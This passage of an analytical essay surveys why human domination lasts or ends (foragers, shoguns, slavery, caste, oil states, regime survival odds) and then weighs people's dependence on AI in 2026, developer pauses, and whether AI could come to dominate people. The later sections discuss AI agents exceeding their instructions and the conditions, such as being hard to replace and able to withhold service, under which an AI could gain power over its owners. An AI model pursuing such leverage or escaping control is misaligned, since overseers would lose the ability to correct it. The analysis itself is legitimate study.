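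These explanations are hard to separate. If the police infiltrate every union, fewer people will strike, and the movement will look badly organised. Participation may therefore have fallen because of what governments have learned.

Chenoweth's "3.5 per cent rule" also concerns participation. According to Wikipedia's *Erica Chenoweth*, every campaign in the original data in which at least 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part had succeeded, as had many smaller ones. Activists have treated this number as a target, but few campaigns have ever been that large, so their perfect record is weak evidence. If the true chance of success were 85 per cent, ten such campaigns would all succeed about one time in five. Success may also draw people in, because cautious people join once a movement looks likely to win.

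Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. Bahrain's protesters were a very large share of its small population, and most were Shia Muslims. The ruling family was Sunni and had recruited many of its police and soldiers from Sunni communities abroad. Saudi Arabia also sent troops to support it. Despite their numbers, the protesters had little hope of winning over the people the government relied on.

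### Small societies without rulers

In some small societies, people resist control before anyone has become a ruler. The African great apes have marked dominance hierarchies, and so do human chiefdoms and kingdoms, yet many nomadic foragers and some tribal farmers live without bosses. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argues that people in these societies keep themselves equal on purpose. Anthropologists had usually explained their equality by circumstances, such as having to move often and being unable to store food. In his view, these societies still have a hierarchy, but a reversed one, in which the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to lead too firmly.

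His survey of reports from many societies found methods ranging from gossip and ridicule to disobedience, desertion, deposition and killing. *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022) describes the milder methods. When a hunter brings home a large animal, his companions call the meat worthless, because a proud man may one day kill somebody. "In this way we cool his heart and make him gentle," one forager explained. If teasing doesn't stop a man from boasting or bossing, the band may act as if he didn't exist.

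These people have an easier task than the subjects of a dictator. Everybody knows everybody, so they can find out what others think. The first person to make an insult about an antelope risks very little, and they act before the upstart has guards or a treasury. Even a strong man is vulnerable when he sleeps, because other men in the camp own weapons.

The older explanation, that circumstances keep foragers equal, may account for much of the pattern Boehm describes, since it's hard to dominate people who can leave. In that case, mockery would be a custom of people who were already equal. Boehm answers that egalitarian behaviour appears in a wide variety of environments, which counts against any single ecological cause but leaves room for several. The psychologists David Erdal and Andrew Whiten accepted that foragers resist domination, but suggested that individuals do it for themselves, each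 refusing to let another get ahead, so that no group needs to act as a ruler.

The equality is also often limited to men. A band that never lets a hunter give orders may still let husbands give orders to their wives, so wives can be controlled even in a society without chiefs. And foraging doesn't guarantee equality, since some foragers, such as those of the Pacific Northwest coast, had nobles and slaves.

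In a passage on P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, Boehm writes of the "potentially explosive political tension" in any reverse dominance hierarchy. Some people still want to dominate, so the others have to keep watching them to maintain the arrangement, much as Simmel's ruler has to keep winning power over his subjects.

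## Why some domination lasts for generations

The foragers Boehm describes stay equal partly because they act against an upstart before he has guards or a treasury. Long-lasting rulers have often acted early too, stopping their subjects from gathering weapons and allies.

The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers of Japan, did this more thoroughly than most. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, date their regime from 1615, and it lasted until 1868. The shoguns made regional lords spend long periods in the capital and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages when they went home. An earlier ruler had begun confiscating peasants' weapons in 1588. Groups of about five village households had to answer for one another's taxes and crimes, so each family had reason to watch its neighbours. From the 1630s almost nobody could lawfully leave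 the country. Peasants still protested thousands of times, and some won lower taxes, but they never removed a shogun. Rival lords overthrew the government after American warships arrived in 1853 and exposed its weakness.

### Closing the ways out

Slavery lasted even longer in the Americas, from around 1500 until Brazil abolished it in 1888. In the American South, the law generally barred slaves from owning guns or meeting without a white person present. White patrols stopped black people on the roads and searched slaves' cabins. After Nat Turner's 1831 revolt in Virginia, several states tightened their bans on teaching slaves to read, partly because a literate slave could forge a travel pass.

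Being hard to replace gives people little power if they can't refuse to work. On many Caribbean sugar estates, deaths outnumbered births, and planters bought more captives to replace the dead. American masters could no longer legally import slaves after Congress banned the trade from 1808. By Emerson's reasoning, the ban should have given the slaves they already had some power over them. But slaves still had no safe way to withhold their labour, and the enslaved population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to almost 4 million in 1860, mostly through births.

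The main exception was the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where slaves revolted in 1791 and founded an independent state in 1804. They made up nearly nine-tenths of the population, compared with about a third in the American South. The French Revolution had also set white colonists and free people of colour against one another. With only one case, we can't tell how much of the revolt's success was due to the slaves' numbers and how much to the conflict among those who ruled them.

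Caste in India divides people into ranked hereditary groups that mostly marry among themselves. B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into a group treated as untouchable and later led the drafting of India's constitution, called this "graded inequality". Everyone except those at the bottom has somebody to look down on. Even people near the bottom therefore have some status to lose from a revolt that would make everybody equal, which makes it harder for the lower groups to form a coalition.

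The economist George Akerlof showed in 1976 that a caste code could survive even if nobody liked it. A shopkeeper who hired an untouchable cook, for example, would lose his customers, because anyone who deals with a rule-breaker becomes an outcast too. So he obeys the code and helps enforce it against other shopkeepers. A large enough group could escape by agreeing to trade with one another, but no single person gains by going first. India abolished untouchability in its 1950 constitution, yet more than a quarter of households admitted to practising it in the India Human Development Survey of 2011–12.

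An autocrat's methods of control are riskier for him than slavery or caste is for the dominant group. His own guards can turn on him, as Rome's Praetorians did when they sold the throne. Kailitz and Stockemer (2015) point out that rivals may also use the benefits that bought their loyalty to act against him. Slavery and caste may have outlasted most autocracies partly because they spread enforcement among so many people that no patrolman or shopkeeper could take over the whole system.

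### Rulers who live off oil

A ruler who gets his money from oil needs taxpayers less. The political scientist Michael Ross tested whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Ross suggested that oil lets a government tax lightly and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say. Oil money can also pay for more soldiers and police. And oil may make a country richer without giving many people the education and skilled jobs that help them organise.

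Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their oil income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. In the same data, they found that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980. Their explanation is reasonable, since the theory concerns money that rulers receive, but it leaves them with a much shorter period of evidence.

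Oil may also protect a ruler more from would-be autocrats than from democrats. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in 2015 that more oil income made rival autocratic groups less likely to replace the regime. It also raised military spending, which may have helped prevent coups.

Even an oil state depends on the people who pump the oil. Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978 and cut production to a fraction of its usual level, which helped bring down the Shah. But a ruler can keep a few thousand oil workers happy, or replace them with foreigners, far more easily than he could satisfy or replace millions of taxpayers.

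### Consent and performance

A ruler doesn't need to stop people from escaping his control if none of them want to. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes claims that the powerful can shape what people want, which could explain why people might not want to escape. But this claim is hard to test, because we rarely know what people would have wanted otherwise. Without some evidence, a researcher could claim that anyone who disagrees with him has the wrong desires.

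John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) examines a poor coal-mining valley in the Appalachians, near the border between Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company had bought most of the land there in the late nineteenth century. Coal companies came to control people's jobs and houses and had great influence over local politics, but residents rarely challenged them. Gaventa traced this silence to a history of defeats. People who had lost their jobs or homes after complaining stopped trying, and he argued that over time they could also stop thinking of their situation as something to complain about. He found more protest in other places and periods where the companies' hold was weaker. When residents gained community organisations and outside allies in the 1970s, they began to raise grievances about land and taxes.

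This is good evidence that people were silent because of the companies' power, not because they were content. It is weaker evidence that power had changed what they wanted, because people who complain as soon as they have allies may have been angry all along.

The political scientist James Scott thought that dominated people usually comply without believing their treatment is fair. In the late 1970s he lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village where poor people were losing wages to combine harvesters. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he describes how the poor were polite to rich farmers but called them greedy in private. Some stole rice, and women who planted the seedlings hinted that they wouldn't work for farmers who hired the machines. The women gave up when farmers threatened to bring in workers from outside.

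In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott called what people say in front of the powerful the "public transcript" and what they say elsewhere the "hidden transcript". Historians mostly have the public version, so they may mistake a performance for belief. Scott allowed that people may come to believe in their own subordination in two situations. In one, they expect to be in charge themselves some day, like young men under the rule of elders. In the other, their superiors isolate them and watch them so closely that they can't talk freely to anybody. Lukes's account could therefore eventually become true of people who had once only been performing, if they were watched closely enough.

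To tell performance from shaped wants, we could change people's risk and their information separately. If villagers who always praise their landlord vote against him once the ballot is secret, their praise was a performance. If they vote for him in secret but turn against him after learning that landlords elsewhere charge half as much, their support was sincere, but he had benefited from their ignorance. If they still vote for him after learning this, he may have shaped their wants more deeply, or they may have good reasons to like him. To find out which, we would have to compare them with similar people who grew up outside his influence.

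Researchers can estimate how much fear inflates a ruler's stated support without waiting for a secret ballot. For *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and three colleagues gave half of a sample of Russians a list of politicians and asked how many they supported. The other half got the same list with Vladimir Putin's name added. Nobody had to say which politicians they supported, but the difference between the two average counts gives an estimate of Putin's support. In early 2015 it was about 80 per cent, only six to nine points below the share who openly said they supported him. Most of his support therefore seems to have been sincere, though the survey can't show how much he would have had without control of the main television channels.

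### How long autocracies last

Some autocracies last much longer than others. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz studied 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as ending when there is a change in the basic rules about which group leaders can come from, so one dictator can succeed another without ending it. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median was only eight years for military regimes and "personalist" ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments.

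Regimes survived the removal of their leader more than half the time. In a given year, monarchs had about a 5 per cent chance of losing power, but their regimes had only a 2 per cent chance of ending, compared with about 13 per cent for military regimes. Most personalist and dominant-party regimes ended by force, such as a coup, uprising or invasion. Fewer than one in five regimes that ended by force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders.

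Settled succession probably helps monarchies survive. If nobody knows who will rule next, courtiers may try to seize power before a rival does. A named heir gives them a reason to wait, but the heir himself then has a reason to seize the throne early. A king's eldest son is often the safest choice, because he is young enough to wait for his father to die. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found in 2014 that European kings between 1000 and 1800 were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited. The 2 per cent figure may still make monarchy look more stable than it is, since many weak monarchies had fallen before 1946 and several of the survivors have oil.

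How long a regime lasts also depends on what we count as its end. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the last two shahs as one regime, from 1925 to 1979. Djuve and colleagues add breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, though an Iranian peasant might not have noticed both changes. For the country-years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy. On the widely used Polity scale of democracy, the median unbroken stretch of undemocratic rule lasted 28 years, twice as long as the median autocratic regime.

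Djuve and colleagues' data cover more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds since 1789. Coups were the most common way for a regime to end, which fits Svolik's figures on leaders. Regimes also tended to break down at the same time. About a fifth of regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, compared with 1 to 5 per cent in a typical year between 1880 and the First World War. A regime's yearly risk therefore depends on what happens elsewhere as well as on its own defences.

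### The yearly chance of ending

If a regime has a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, however long it has already lasted, as was roughly true of monarchies, its chance of surviving a century is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. So a few regimes will last for many generations by luck alone, without becoming any more secure.

The outcome is very different if the risk keeps falling fast enough. Suppose that *h* is 2 per cent in each of the first ten years, 1 per cent in each of the next ten, and continues to halve every decade. Multiplying its yearly chances of survival, as we did for the ruling family whose risk halved every year, gives:

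(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃) … ≈ 0.67

About two-thirds of such regimes would last forever, because their yearly chances of ending add up to 0.4. When the yearly chances are small, the chance of lasting forever is roughly *e* raised to minus their sum, and *e*⁻⁰·⁴ is about 0.67. A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its yearly chances of ending add up to a finite number and none of them is 100 per cent.

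A regime can therefore be certain to end even if its yearly risk of ending, *h*, keeps falling. Suppose that *h* is a half in the first year, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. These fractions shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The chance of lasting *T* years is 1/(*T* + 1), which also shrinks towards zero, so the regime will certainly end.

| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Never ends |
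|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13% | about 1 in a million | practically zero | 0 |
| Always 2% | 13% | about 1 in 600 million | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2%, halving every decade | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Real political arrangements may resemble the third row. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how long countries kept roughly the same institutions between 1900 and 2021, whether or not they were democracies. An arrangement was about half as likely to last twenty years as ten, and about half as likely to last forty as twenty. This pattern implies a yearly risk of ending of roughly one divided by the arrangement's age, or about 10 per cent after ten years and 1 per cent after a hundred. If the pattern continued indefinitely, every arrangement would end, even though the average duration would be infinite. But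 we can't infer the risk in year 500 from 122 years of data.

A falling average also doesn't show that any particular regime is becoming safer. Suppose half of a group of new regimes have a constant yearly risk of 13 per cent and the other half 2 per cent. The average risk is 7.5 per cent at first. After twenty years most of the higher-risk regimes have gone, and the average among the survivors is only 2.9 per cent. It would be wrong to extend this trend to zero, because the average can never fall below 2 per cent.

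*Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (Washington State University, 2023) describes a study of 324 premodern states over five millennia. Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. This differs from the pattern for regimes but doesn't contradict it, because a state can outlive many regimes. Since the risk levelled off above zero, even a long-lived state would eventually end.

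### Caplan on totalitarian rule

Totalitarian governments, such as those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao, tried to control nearly every part of life. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), argues that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to try to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants.

In a chapter excerpt he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether the totalitarian regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao were bound to be short-lived or just unlucky. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's. Stalin and Mao died in power, and their successors relaxed control because they were less committed to the original aims. Caplan concludes that a totalitarian state must solve the problem of succession to last. But as long as freer countries exist, it must also keep up with them, and it will fall behind if its future leaders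 know nothing of the outside world. Leaders who do learn about it see that people live better elsewhere and may lose faith in the system.

A durable totalitarian state would therefore need a reliable way to produce committed successors, or a ruler who didn't die. It would also need a world without freer rivals, which is why Caplan fears world government. On Econlib (2008), he warns that people who want a world government to deal with global dangers may be preparing the way for a worse danger. He guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* offers a guess of below 1 per cent for stable totalitarianism, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

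Comparison with the outside world may matter less than Caplan thinks. Power in North Korea has passed from father to son twice since 1948, even with a much richer South Korea next door. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, but he has not dismantled his family's rule. An heir who no longer believes in the regime may still want to keep his wealth and his life. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used surveys of young East Germans to study the effect of West German television, which people around Dresden couldn't receive. They concluded that watching it made people more satisfied with the East German regime, probably because it was entertaining. But those viewers were not future party leaders, so Caplan could still be right about the elite.

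His argument is also better at explaining why regimes give up totalitarian aims than why domination ends. Mao's successors abandoned much of his programme, but the Communist Party still rules China. A world government would have no foreign rivals, but its ruler would still have guards and ministers who might want to replace him.

### Whether the past shows that every regime will end

We can't conclude from history that every future regime will end, although a common reply is that they will because every past one has. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, all past totalitarian regimes have given way to outside forces, internal resistance or a gradual change of values. Djuve and colleagues open their paper by stating that all political regimes eventually die, but their data include a category for regimes that still exist, which can't count as evidence either way until they end. Nor could anyone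 have observed a regime that lasts forever, because recorded history is finite.

The number of relevant cases matters too. Suppose there had been ten totalitarian regimes, each with a one in four chance of never ending. All ten would still have ended about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰). If the chance were only one in ten or one in twenty, all ten would be much more likely to end, so seeing them all end would be weak evidence against a chance that small. There is stronger evidence that ordinary regimes very rarely last forever, because there have been many more of them, but most of their rulers had neither the means nor the wish to control people as completely as totalitarian rulers did.

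The past is a better guide if the dangers that ended earlier regimes also threaten later ones. Rulers have always faced old age, guards who might change sides, neighbours who might invade and subjects who might rebel. Anyone who thinks a future regime would escape these dangers has to explain what would remove each one and why new ones wouldn't replace them. Suppose a regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, and each of the four dangers accounts for half a percentage point of that risk. A ruler who eliminated three of them would raise the regime's chance of lasting a century from 13 to 61 per cent, but its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be less than 1 per cent.

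## Which way dependence runs between people and AI in 2026

All the relations described so far have been between humans. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude now write, program and carry out long tasks on computers, and people currently control them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, decide what to train, whom to sell it to and when to switch it off. The first possible reversal between people and AI would therefore be people losing that control. We can judge how close that is by asking, as Emerson would, how much each side needs the other and how easily each could replace the other.

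An AI system such as Claude needs electricity and other resources to run. These needs give people power over it, in Emerson's sense, only if it has goals that switching it off would frustrate. If it has no such goals, people can still switch it off, as they can unplug a kettle, but threatening to do so gives them no bargaining power over it.

### What AI systems need from people

Advanced chips are the hardest of these needs to get from another supplier. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train the most capable models, and its quarterly sales passed $100 billion for the first time in November, according to Newcomer's *After Anthropic Euphoria, Nvidia, AMD & the Broader Market*. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), from the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are trying to rely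 less on Nvidia's chips. But one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips that these companies design, and it buys its most sophisticated machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A developer that loses access to TSMC therefore has very few alternatives, even if it can do without Nvidia.

Electricity comes from many suppliers, but a data centre can't easily move to another grid once it is built. Building one is also expensive. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are on track to invest more than $700 billion this year, much of it in AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*. OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on computing between 2026 and 2030. It expects to spend $278 billion more than it earns through 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

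Developers therefore need investors and lenders, who grew more cautious in November. Newcomer reports that Wall Street firms had not yet paid out any of the roughly $500 billion in data-centre loans they had promised in August. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, rose to almost 18 per cent, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A developer can replace any one lender, but lenders watch each other, like the people in Granovetter's crowd, and may all stop lending at once.

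Governments can refuse permission to build a data centre or run a model, and a developer can't change governments without moving abroad. American export controls limit which chips it could take there. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, investors began to worry about tougher AI rules and more obstacles to construction. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has himself proposed a law that would let regulators block a model's training as well as its release.

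AI systems also need someone to train them. People still choose the data, decide which behaviour to reward and judge whether a new model is good enough, but AI systems do a growing share of the rest.

A developer is also a supplier that an AI system may or may not be able to replace. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and could stop running the model. Amazon has published the weights of a model called Ergo, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and Amazon can't take those copies back.

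### What people need from AI

Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, including over 50 million consumer subscribers, and over 9 million paying business users. These figures measure how widely people use AI, not how badly off they would be without it. A weekly user who only asks ChatGPT for recipes, for example, could go back to a cookbook.

Businesses can also change supplier. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal comparison of what businesses spent on OpenAI and on Anthropic. OpenAI's share rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent after it released GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, so they probably exaggerate how easily a typical business can switch. They still suggest that many businesses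 are in the position of Patterson's planter, who needed labour but could replace any particular worker.

Some of the best figures on dependence come from Anthropic. The company says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its systems in May 2026, a figure that Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) repeats. It also says Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the research, and the 26 per cent includes work that Claude led under human supervision. The share of code is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. A secretary who drafts 80 per cent of a minister's letters may have some influence but doesn't necessarily set the policy.

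METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, worked inside Anthropic from August to October. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

We can use this to estimate how much Anthropic would slow down without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, a drop of 40 per cent. METR's range for the new pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old one, so the drop could be anywhere from 18 to 53 per cent. Anthropic would be much slower, but it could carry on. The estimate is uncertain, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

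As Claude does more of Anthropic's research, Anthropic depends more on Claude, and building future versions of Claude depends less on human researchers. Mathur reports that Anthropic is also replacing other companies' software with its own, which Claude helps to write. The company will then depend less on those suppliers and more on Claude.

People can become more dependent on AI without wanting it more if they lose the ability to manage without it, which in Emerson's terms makes their alternatives worse. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may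 explain part of the fall.

In a randomised experiment that Anthropic published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The experiment shows that people who use AI may fail to gain a new skill, which isn't the same as losing an old one, and it covered only a short period of learning.

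Users may feel more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Many said that AI had made them better able to shape their lives, and its mistakes seldom discouraged them. One business owner's chatbot kept promising her an investor presentation, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She made it herself and went on using the chatbot. Many participants also worried about becoming dependent, including a man who had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

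People in the study with the least predictable lives tended to use chatbots for more things and reported the largest gains. One woman, who had several jobs and felt estranged from her friends and family, relied on hers as a trainer, nutritionist and adviser. She would presumably lose more without it than someone who could ask a friend. We can't tell from the study how common this is, because it included only daily users and relied heavily on self-reports. Several of the researchers worked for Google, which sells a chatbot.

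### What developers withheld in 2026

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI slowed its training in August. In September the company stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally while it tightened security. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

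Anthropic made a similar decision in the autumn, moving the start of training for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the delay on 30 November. Anthropic also waits 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors, though it exempts safety work.

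These decisions show that developers can still withhold what AI systems need. They are weaker evidence that developers could do so if the models resisted, since nobody has shown that the models had any stake in the outcome. Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. But the company had also disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something.

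Nobody has published a full account of the costs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing. Where that overhead applies, a fixed budget buys about 83 per cent as much AI work as before (1/1.2). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than in September and almost 20 per cent below target. But NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* links the shortfall largely to customers' cool response to OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2, and doesn't mention the pauses.

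Anthropic's main loss may be its lead over competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He calls the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay became news, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

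A slowdown in AI progress would hurt some suppliers more than the developers' richest competitors. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Two days later, as investors weighed a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3 per cent while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Those three companies could save money by buying fewer chips.

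Training is also one of the easier things for a developer to withhold. Világgazdaság reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that only 27 per cent of it went to paid use. A developer can therefore postpone training for a few weeks without turning away a customer. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks use every day would be much harder, and an 11-day pause in training is little evidence of whether a company would do it.

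One developer's restraint also does little to reduce the supply of AI. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model. A developer that holds back is in the same position as DoorDash's couriers, who couldn't stop others from taking the orders they refused. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He wants a law that would slow all the leading American developers together, which in Emerson's terms would make them act as a coalition.

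The usual objection is that China would overtake the American developers, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States would lose part of its lead in a slowdown and probably not all of it. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy or learn from American work. A slowdown would give them fewer new American models to learn from. If the argument is right, the American developers could jointly withhold much more than any of them could alone, but nobody has tried it.

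### Coeckelbergh's master

In *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that the main problem with machines is that we remain their masters, not that they will enslave us, as people have long warned. He thought automation threatens to put us in the position of Hegel's master. We would become "vulnerable, alienated, and automated masters" who depend on machines to do things for us and lose direct contact with the world.

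He doesn't count supervising a machine as work in the relevant sense, because the supervisor isn't shaping anything. Repairing the machine does count, and takes practical knowledge that a supervisor may lack. By this standard, a programmer who spends all day approving Claude's code is more like Hegel's master than his servant, until she has to fix the code herself.

The comparison leaves out the servant's half of Hegel's story, since nobody has shown that a language model fears death or sees its own thought in what it makes. Juchniewicz (2024) also uses a one-sided model of recognition for people and technology instead of Hegel's mutual one. Coeckelbergh himself later questioned the language of masters and slaves, finding it more useful for what it reveals about relations between people, such as what happens to workers when a company automates their jobs.

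A master who depends on a machine is vulnerable, but that doesn't necessarily give the machine any power. If a diabetic can get the insulin she needs to stay alive from only one company, that company has power over her because it can raise the price, but the insulin itself has none. Emerson assumed that whoever gains power from dependence is a person or group who might want something in return. If a hospital can no longer read its scans without a certain program, the company that can change the program or cancel the contract has power over the hospital.

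The program itself would have power only if it could pursue aims and withhold its service to achieve them. A broken scanner stops working but isn't trying to achieve anything, while a chess program pursues checkmate but can't refuse to play until its owner buys a faster computer. The program would also have to be hard to replace, or the hospital could install a competitor's product or go back to an earlier version.

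Current AI systems meet these conditions only in part. Chatbots refuse some requests, but mostly because their developers trained them to, so the refusals usually serve the developers' aims. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, which suggests that such systems don't reliably keep to the aims people give them. But a system that departs from its instructions has little to bargain with if its users can switch to another.

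### Rule by AI and rule through AI

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that AI is more than an instrument, and that some advanced systems are already a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and businesses. It gives them this status because they screen job applicants, decide on loans and direct the flow of information with little human involvement. The claim is about how AI systems function in society and doesn't require them to be conscious.

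When a bank uses AI to decide on loans and its managers can double the number of approvals by changing a setting, the managers have a large M, in Dahl's sense, over who gets a loan, and the software is their tool. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues have a better case if nobody at the bank understands how the system decides, or if most banks use the same model and together turn away a group that none of them meant to exclude. Even then, an effect that nobody is pursuing is more like a general bias in a community than the act of a ruler.

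Rule through AI means that some people use AI systems to control others, as Uber does in a mild way when its software sets drivers' pay. Rule by AI would mean that the systems direct their owners as well as everyone else. To tell them apart, we would have to know whether a change ordered by the owners would take effect if it conflicted with the system's aims. It would do so only under rule through AI. Years of smooth operation wouldn't settle the question if the owners had never given such an order.

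A safeguard that prevents AI from ruling people may do nothing to stop a few people from using AI to rule everyone else. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders published a statement called "People must remain in control of the future", a title that doesn't specify which people. That condition would be met even if a few managers had perfect control of a system that ran a country and most of the population had no control over it.

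Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a related objection to Amodei's proposed law. According to Freedom Bunker, he asked who would watch the officials with the power to switch AI off, and argued that large developers would use the rules to keep out competitors. He has an interest in lighter regulation, but he is right that an off switch gives power to whoever controls it.

If an AI system did come to control the bank's managers, they would go from controlling it to being controlled by it. A loan applicant who never had any say over the system would only have a new controller, and she might not find out.

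## Whether AI domination of people could be stable

If a bank's managers lost control of their software, they might get it back a week later by installing an older version. The software wouldn't have dominated them in the strict sense, because they had a realistic way to take back control. Nobody has seen an AI dominate people in that sense, so arguments about whether such domination could last start from what has weakened human rulers and consider whether an AI controller would have the same weaknesses.

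### Whether an AI system can hold power

Lazar thinks an AI system can itself have power over people, so "AI domination" doesn't always mean domination by the system's owner, as it would if power existed only between people. In his view, a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect that person, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. Software that applies fixed rules doesn't meet the last condition, because whoever set the rules has the power. A system may meet it if it learned its own behaviour and works too fast, and on too large a scale, for its owners to control. It doesn't have to be conscious or morally responsible to have power.

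Lazar counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. They can have a large effect on a population even if they barely affect each person. In an evenly divided electorate of a million, a chatbot that moved one voter in 200 from one side to the other would change the margin by 10,000 votes. But it's doubtful that these systems escape their developers' control. A developer can't check every reply, so a chatbot may have some power over what a user believes on a given day, but over a year the developer can retrain or withdraw it.

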